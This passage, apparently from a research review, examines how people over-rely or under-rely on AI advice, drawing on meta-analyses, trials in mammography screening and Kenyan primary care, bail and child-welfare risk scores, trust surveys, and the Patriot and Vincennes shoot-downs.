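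That argument does not establish which error people make more often, because a harmful override is under-reliance but a helpful one is not over-reliance. The answer can also depend on whether errors are counted in total or as a share of the opportunities to make them. In the 100-case example, the doctor under-relied nine times and over-relied four times, but these were 30% of the opportunities to under-rely and 40% of the opportunities to over-rely. A more accurate AI gives people more opportunities to reject right advice and fewer to accept wrong advice, so under-reliance could become the more frequent error even if people's habits stayed the same.

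Reviews that look for only one of the errors cannot settle the question. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, published in journals between January 2015 and April 2025. They accepted only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, and their search terms included both phrases but not under-reliance or algorithm aversion. Studies selected this way cannot show how common over-reliance is. The review is more useful for understanding when over-reliance occurs. Romeo and Conti found that explanations could strengthen misplaced trust if they were too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. They think the most promising remedy is to get people to check the advice themselves.

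In their summary of earlier research, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025, *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*) give examples of people rejecting advice because of a bias against AI and of people following wrong advice, but do not rank the two errors. Their main contribution is a theory of where synergy comes from, which they illustrate with two experiments. In one, people estimated house prices with advice from an AI. The AI had only a table of data, while the people could also see a photograph of the house. The pairs did better than either people or the AI alone, which supports the idea that a person adds most when they know something the AI does not.

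Individual experiments have found both under-reliance and over-reliance on AI. In the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight, which one of the researchers calls "AI neglect" in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament, some strong teams under-relied on their AIs and some weak teams over-relied on them. The teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one, but they did so more than 10% of the time when both of their AIs gave the same wrong answer. None of these reviews and meta-analyses counts both errors across a representative set of experiments, so they don't establish which is more common in general.

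### What stronger AI changes

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly tested software that classifies or predicts, and AI has become much stronger since they ended. If AI is better than people at more tasks, more experiments will resemble those in which pairs did worse than the AI alone, so average synergy should fall. Average augmentation should rise, because it was larger than average, at 0.74, in experiments where the AI alone outperformed people. Both predictions assume that people treat a stronger AI much as they treated a weaker one. If they defer to it more, pairs will score closer to the AI, but they will outperform it only if people also correct some of its errors.

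The early trend did not fit this prediction. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall synergy or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled experiments on generative AI, which includes language models. Their release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the 2024 set. Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals overlap with those from 2024, so they do not establish that synergy has worsened, and augmentation has not risen as the inference predicted. When experiments with unusual results were left out, synergy was −0.20. Only 171 of the effects, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. For the rest, it is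 unknown whether the people who improved with AI would have done even better by accepting all of its answers.

This time, explanations were associated with greater augmentation. As in the early experiments on explanations, this is not evidence that people had become better at catching errors. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with greater augmentation and synergy, which fits what Vaccaro and colleagues had suggested in 2024. But these associations come from tests of many such features, with no correction for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

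AI agents did almost all of the work for this analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and will update it as new studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, checked another 30 per stage and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with only 30 papers checked, as many as one in ten papers overall could still contain errors. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so most of the experiments probably tested models weaker than today's best.

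*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across medical studies, clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of the documents still contained or involved factual errors, and three studies found no overall time savings. Similarly, HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a health forum's copy of a research abstract, describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which teams rarely achieved full synergy and junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones.

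In those 52 studies, clinicians improved more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to judge the case first. This favours giving AI advice first over using AI as a second reader, at least for average performance. But clinicians who see the advice immediately may follow it more often, which would raise their average score when the AI is good and make them more likely to err when it is wrong. A hospital choosing between the two arrangements would need to know how its clinicians perform when the AI is wrong, as well as on average.

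## Studies of systems in use: clinics, courts and child welfare

Field studies follow people at work, so they can capture fatigue, pressure from managers, queues in the waiting room and habits that take months to form. Radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme, for example, read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In an experiment, a radiologist reads a few dozen images, knowing that no patient's treatment depends on the answers.

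Researchers who study systems in use usually give up a known right answer and a comparison in which only the AI differs. If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal, nobody takes a tissue sample, so a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. A clinic that installs an AI adviser may also retrain staff and change procedures in the same month, so an improvement may have little to do with the AI. Some field studies avoid these problems by randomly assigning people or following patients for years.

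### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place in Sweden's public screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and supported radiologists in detecting cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

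Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for detection and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
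| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared)** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Radiologists' reading workload** | 44% lower | Baseline |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Counting interval cancers helps show how accurate the readings were, which nobody could know on the day of the screening, so the trial took years to complete.

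The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI as no worse than ordinary screening if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reported fewer interval cancers, but the difference could be due to chance. The reduction in workload is much more certain.

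The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening rather than in the following two years (with AI, 6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55 per 1,000 women, or 80.5%), and it rose mostly because screening found more cancers. For every 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light after those two years or never caused any trouble. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. The expert panel thinks early detection is the better explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If later screening rounds find correspondingly fewer cancers in the AI group, that would support the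 panel's view.

The MASAI trial compared two complete arrangements, so it cannot separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the AI's help with detection. It also doesn't show how often radiologists accepted wrong advice. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the laboratory, and could have done so on individual images in the trial. But the trial's AI made errors at its natural rate, and the arrangement with AI still found more cancers with no more false alarms.

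Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept human and AI judgements separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set level, the image went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist found it suspicious. This worked better than ordinary double reading but, unlike MASAI's sorting, did not save reading time.

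Field results are also specific to the version of the software used. MASAI used version 1.7 of its program. In *Performance across different versions*, version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rule, more of these cancers would get two readers with version 2.1. But both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the newer one was no better at flagging the cancers that screening misses.

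### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship and often works without a senior colleague to consult. In 2024 Penda gave its staff AI Consult, a language model that commented on a visit if the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers found many cases in which they disregarded correct advice.

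Penda then switched to a new version of AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, that checked the clinician's notes at each step without waiting for a request. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow bell meant advice that the clinician could choose to read. A red alert opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still reject the advice. The tool was still a back-up assistant, but the clinician no longer had to suspect a mistake before getting help.

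*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians the new version of AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

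The raters judged these errors from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult also changed how those notes were written. By the end of the study, the median note had about 600 characters with the AI and 490 without. Errors in taking a patient's history fell most, by 32%, but some of that improvement may be only in the notes. A clinician who always asks about allergies but records the answer only after an alert would seem to have become more thorough. Better notes are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, and their agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

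During the first month, AI Consult had little effect on diagnosis or treatment because clinicians acted on few of its red alerts. Penda also ran the tool invisibly for clinicians who did not have it, and in both groups between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Coaching may not explain all of this improvement, because Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month.

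Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for agreeing with the AI, whether or not it is right. This worked at Penda because the alerts were generally good. With a less accurate AI, the same incentive would encourage over-reliance, which would appear as an improvement in the hospital's own statistics.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients for this follow-up. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

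A later randomised trial in the same network had a different funder, the Gates Foundation. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

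Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because many clinics' patients were split very unevenly between the two groups. Kawangware, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. The adjustment is reasonable, but the estimate is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on that adjustment.

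The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. It could easily have missed a smaller reduction, which might still be worthwhile given that the model cost about four cents per patient. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths.

An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the clinicians' work higher when they had the AI. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Patients did no better, for several possible reasons. About 98% of them avoided treatment failure, so a better plan could have changed the two-week result for only a few. The notes may also have improved more than the care. When the researchers checked particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics,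 they found no clear difference between the groups, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified. This is strong evidence of under-reliance in daily work, but it provides little evidence about over-reliance because only 42 of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the AI, so its results better show what happens when an employer installs such a system and lets people decide how to use it.

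The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's comparison group may have already used AI Consult for weeks and kept what they had learned. This would make the AI look less useful than it was.

Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and says she would have missed it on any other day. In the earlier study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they were not yet reliably visible. Neither case can establish how often the AI saves a child, but the death illustrates that good advice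 is of little use if it does not reach the clinician.

### Skill and doubt after months of use

Colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, may offer a modern example of Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Doctors there then performed some examinations with the AI and some without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after.

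| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the AI arrived, unassisted** | 795 | 28.4% |
| **After it arrived, unassisted** | 648 | 22.4% |
| **After it arrived, with the AI** | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unassisted examinations had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Inexperience cannot explain the fall, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have become used to the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

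But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI. The patients may have differed too. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas less often than the same centres had without it in the first. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if workload or a change in patients had lowered detection both with and without AI. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill, and a temporary lapse of attention would fit the figures equally well. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, then compare both groups' unassisted examinations.

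In the first Kenyan study, by contrast, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see it, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. They may partly have learned to write what would avoid a red response. Still, AI Consult told them what was wrong and why after they had made their own decision, whereas the colonoscopy system marked the growth while the doctor was still looking for it. Advice that comes after a decision leaves the person more practice, so it seems less likely to erode skill.

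Long use does not necessarily lead people to defer to AI. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments used different AI systems to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than they had been without it.

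Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They put effort into questioning each result, working out what the AI might have responded to and how that related to what they knew. The other two departments did not do this and did not use the results consistently. A radiologist who cannot ask why the software marked a shadow has to investigate it again or choose between two unexplained verdicts, and there is little time to investigate when the patient list is full.

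Rejecting advice for this reason may be sensible even when the AI is accurate on average, because the radiologist is responsible for this patient and cannot tell whether the AI is wrong in this case. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how people worked rather than how many diagnoses they got right, so they cannot show which department's patients fared best. Lack of explanation is only part of the problem. AI Consult gave a reason with each alert, but clinicians in the trial still did not follow most of its advice in full.

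### Bail and the outcome nobody sees

In many US courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Some judges see a risk score calculated from facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record. To test whether the judge or the algorithm decides better, researchers need to know whether defendants miss court dates or commit crimes when released, and they can't observe this for defendants who are kept in jail. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the human decision selects which cases get an outcome, or label.

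Suppose two defendants have the same risk score, and a judge releases one but jails the other because he threatened a witness in the corridor. The released defendant returns to court. An analyst who doesn't know about the threat might assume that the jailed defendant would have behaved equally well, and wrongly count the judge's decision as a mistake. MASAI avoided most of this problem because researchers could follow women whether or not a radiologist had recalled them.

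Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed nearly 1,900 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge received a score called the Public Safety Assessment. Receiving the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to how defendants behaved. It may have led to milder decisions for women and harsher ones for men with high scores, but Imai and colleagues treated this evidence as only suggestive.

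*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later paper on the same court by Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, examined the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The judge could release a defendant on a signed promise to return or demand cash bail. Imaginary figures for two groups of 100 defendants show how accuracy can be compared even though some outcomes are not observed.

| | Released on a promise, no new arrest | Released on a promise, new arrest | Cash bail |
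|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge without the score** | 64 | 16 | 20 |
| **Judge with the score** | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Defendants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released unconditionally. The judge with the score released four fewer of these people, and must therefore have demanded bail from four more people who did not need it. The judge also released six fewer people who went on to be arrested, so errors fell by two in total. This can be calculated without knowing which of the people given cash bail would have behaved well. Whether two fewer errors is an improvement depends on how one weighs an unnecessary demand for bail against a new crime.

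In the real data, receiving the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the algorithm automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. They could calculate only a range of possible results for this second comparison, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge did not, and nobody could observe what those people would have done.

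Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about most judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied a court where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants and 10% of those released commit misconduct, while a lenient judge releases 90% and 16% of those released do. If this trend were linear, about 18% would commit misconduct if a judge released everyone. The researchers used estimates of this kind to compare each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

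By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and the whole analysis depends on extrapolating from lenient judges to a hypothetical one who releases everyone. The differences between judges still matter for policy. On these figures, most overrides would be bad if a court allowed them all, but abolishing overrides would also remove the good ones.

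The two sets of results can both be right. The Wisconsin study followed essentially one judge, who may have resembled the best 10% of judges in the other court, and the two courts used different algorithms. As the break-even rule implies, a judge's overrides can improve decisions when the score is crude and worsen them when it is more accurate. Neither study is strong evidence about judges in general, but Angelova and colleagues compared many judges, so their study is better evidence of how widely judges vary.

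### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers don't have to follow the score, but they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases.

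For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the inputs to the scores, so workers saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The fault had created something close to an experiment with planted errors, but with real families and workers who did not know their responses would be studied.

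Workers were less likely to follow the tool when it showed a wrong score, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. For example, if two families both had a displayed score of 18 but one should have had a 9, the county was less likely to investigate that one. The fault also helped with the selective-labels problem, because De-Arteaga and colleagues could check whether workers resisted faulty scores without knowing what would have happened to children whose cases the county did not investigate.

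De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so the workers were paying it some attention. They also departed from the score more often when it was wrong, but that alone does not show attention, because someone who never looked at the score and judged each family from the records would have done the same. The workers may have noticed that a particular score looked odd, or just given it limited weight alongside everything else they knew. In either case, their own judgement gave families some protection from the fault.

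Two kinds of information probably made this possible. Workers heard the caller's account of what had happened to the child, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records, including much of the information that the software had miscalculated. If the score suggested a long history of trouble but the file showed one old report, the worker had a reason to doubt the score that someone who saw only the score would not have had.

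Judges also have extra information, such as the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's behaviour in court. But most of it bears on a prediction that remains uncertain even when the score is calculated correctly. A judge who thinks a defendant looks untrustworthy cannot check that impression against a file, and the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study who reacted most to striking details tended to do worse. The call workers had an advantage because they still had access to the facts when the software's data were wrong, but this would not help them notice that a correctly calculated score had overestimated the danger to a particular child.

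The studies also measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that call workers departed more often from wrong scores than from right ones, while Angelova and colleagues measured whether judges' overrides led to better results than the algorithm. The call workers' overrides might not have led to better results, since people can be better at spotting bad advice than at replacing it. A later study of the same hotline by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that workers reduced the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children from the 20% that following the tool alone would have produced to 9%. This is a reason to value the workers' discretion, although a smaller gap does not prove that they chose the right families to investigate.

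## Surveys and accident reports

Surveys can record what people want from AI before they have used it, and accident reports cover disasters that no researcher could ethically stage. Experiments and field studies rarely cover either. But surveys record only stated trust, and accident reports cover only failures. Investigators also know the outcome. Someone who knows that a radar contact was an airliner can easily pick out the three signs that pointed to an airliner, although the crew saw them among dozens of others.

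### Who people want to judge them

In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) asked 610 people in Italy who should make important decisions about them. One question asked respondents to imagine being falsely accused of a crime and to choose among a judge, a citizens' jury, a panel of judges, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, and a jury or panel that includes or uses such an AI. Other questions concerned a job interview and a mortgage application.

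Respondents favoured arrangements in which people decide with AI support, such as judges who use an AI in court. Milella and Cabitza do not publish the share who chose each option, so the strength of this preference is unknown. The results also depend on which options were offered. Two of the six options for the trial combined people with AI, so about a third of respondents would have picked one of them if everyone had chosen at random. The interview question offered a person supported by an AI, while the mortgage question offered a committee with an AI as a member, which is closer to an equal partnership. Someone who wanted a single loan officer to decide with an AI's advice could not choose that.

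People who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to defer to AI. The strongest correlation, 0.26, was with willingness to let a consistently more accurate AI replace experts, and it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in answers. For the criminal trial, the correlation was 0.18, or about 3%. Milella and Cabitza doubt that such small differences would be noticeable in practice. They recruited computer science students and then people earlier respondents knew, and over 60% of the sample was under 26, so the results may not apply to older people dealing with a court or a bank.

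In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the popular arrangement often performed worse than the AI alone. Preferring it can still be reasonable. A defendant, for example, may accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a judge who has to give reasons and whose decision a higher court can overturn.

### Stated trust and behaviour on the same task

A survey can include a task to show what people do as well as what they say. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended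 an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their original answer.

They changed it 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compared this behaviour with each person's background in AI, which they scored from 0 to 1 using quiz questions, familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people with the lowest score would switch after AI advice 20% of the time. The figure rises to 25% for people with more background and falls to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

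The drop in switching at the highest experience scores is less certain than it looks. The published coefficients give a rate of 16% for a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9, where the predicted rate is about 19%. At that rate, the most experienced people would switch about as often as people with no experience. Also, the predicted peak is at a score of about 0.42, which fewer than a quarter of participants reached, although the raw averages peak at a lower score.

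Participants who changed their answers were not necessarily over-relying on the advice, because it was often right. Among those who had done badly in the practice rounds, about 50% of switches were to the right answer for people with little background in AI, rising to nearly 70% for those with the most. Experience with AI therefore seems to have helped weaker participants choose which advice to take, which the curve alone cannot show.

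In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1** | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| **Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people** | −7 points | +27 points |
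| **Correct in practice rounds** | 77% | 52% |
| **Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all trials** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Switched when the AI was wrong, after statistical adjustment** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Did not switch to a right AI answer, share of all trials** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept wrong advice, although the two groups' overall trust scores were almost the same. The single statement about accuracy was more informative, since the cadets tended to reject it and the public tended to agree. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This sensitivity to testing is closer to what Lee and See meant by appropriate trust than a high or low trust score would be.

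Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, whereas the public did little better than guessing during practice. After adjustment for practice scores, the two groups still differed in how often they accepted wrong advice, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to military training.

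It is doubtful that the last row of the table supports Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They describe the figures as covering cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the public's total of 1,592 trials is close to the 1,560 expected if every AI recommendation in the easier rounds counted (702 people, five rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine). Half of those recommendations would have been right, so if people rejected right advice in 45% of all trials, they failed to switch in about 90% of the cases where the AI was right. Many of them had probably given the right answer already. If so, the figure counts agreement as rejection, and the study does not show which error was more common.

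### What US officers say about military AI

The officers who would decide how to use such systems are harder to recruit. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the AI's purpose, precision and independence, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated the AI. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the ratings.

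Officers rated their trust on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), averaging 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes, and more when people kept some control and international rules applied. Their trust evidently depended on the system and the conditions of its use, and their preferences match many of the safeguards that critics of military AI want.

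However, the descriptions given to officers included how many civilians had died and how much the AI had contributed to the mission, which a commander does not know when approving a strike. The ratings therefore show which results would earn an officer's trust, but they are weak evidence of whether the officer would question a recommendation before the results were known. In *Trust but verify*, a Brookings summary of the research, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes the sample as unrepresentative of the US military.

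In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. They might do so because a rival army has the same technology or because a superior has already chosen it.

### Two mistaken shoot-downs

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. Its criteria for recognising such missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and the investigators thought they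 should have matched the threat from Iraq more closely. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators had limited information about what else was in the air.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

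On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In its 2005 report on Patriot, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft with nine attacks by enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, misclassifying even one in 10,000 would have produced about four false targets, almost half the number of real missile attacks. The task force considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for these conditions and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

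The crew of USS Vincennes made a different kind of error. On 3 July 1988, while the US cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter and then that it was descending towards the ship.

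The F-14 identification came from a military code that an operator reported seeing. The ship had probably picked up that code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 had just left, because the operator had not adjusted the equipment to follow the airliner. Fogarty concluded that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. After the first report of an F-14, people seem to have made later information fit the attack they expected.

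| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the system showed** | An anti-radiation missile | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code |
| **What the crew believed** | An anti-radiation missile | A descending fighter |
| **What the aircraft was** | A friendly jet | A climbing airliner |
| **Time to decide** | About one minute | Less than four minutes |
| **How human control failed** | The crew accepted a wrong classification | The crew misread correct data |

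Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes case as an example of harm from algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output. Fogarty's findings support the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the altitude and the civilian code correctly. People decided what the aircraft was, and they believed they were acting on the ship's data, so more trust in Aegis would not have helped a sailor who had misread its display.

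The Patriot case fits over-reliance better, but the crew were not the only cause. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is responsible for the resulting errors. The Patriot crew had learned to trust the system and had little other information, so it would be unfair to describe their decision simply as a lapse of attention.

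A remedy for one of these failures could make the other worse. A longer pause for human judgement would probably have saved the Tornado. The Vincennes crew had more time than the Patriot crew and used some of it to convince each other of something false. An automatic warning that the supposed attacker was climbing might have helped them more than extra time. Requiring a person to approve every shot would have prevented neither disaster, since crews decided to fire at both the Tornado and the airliner.

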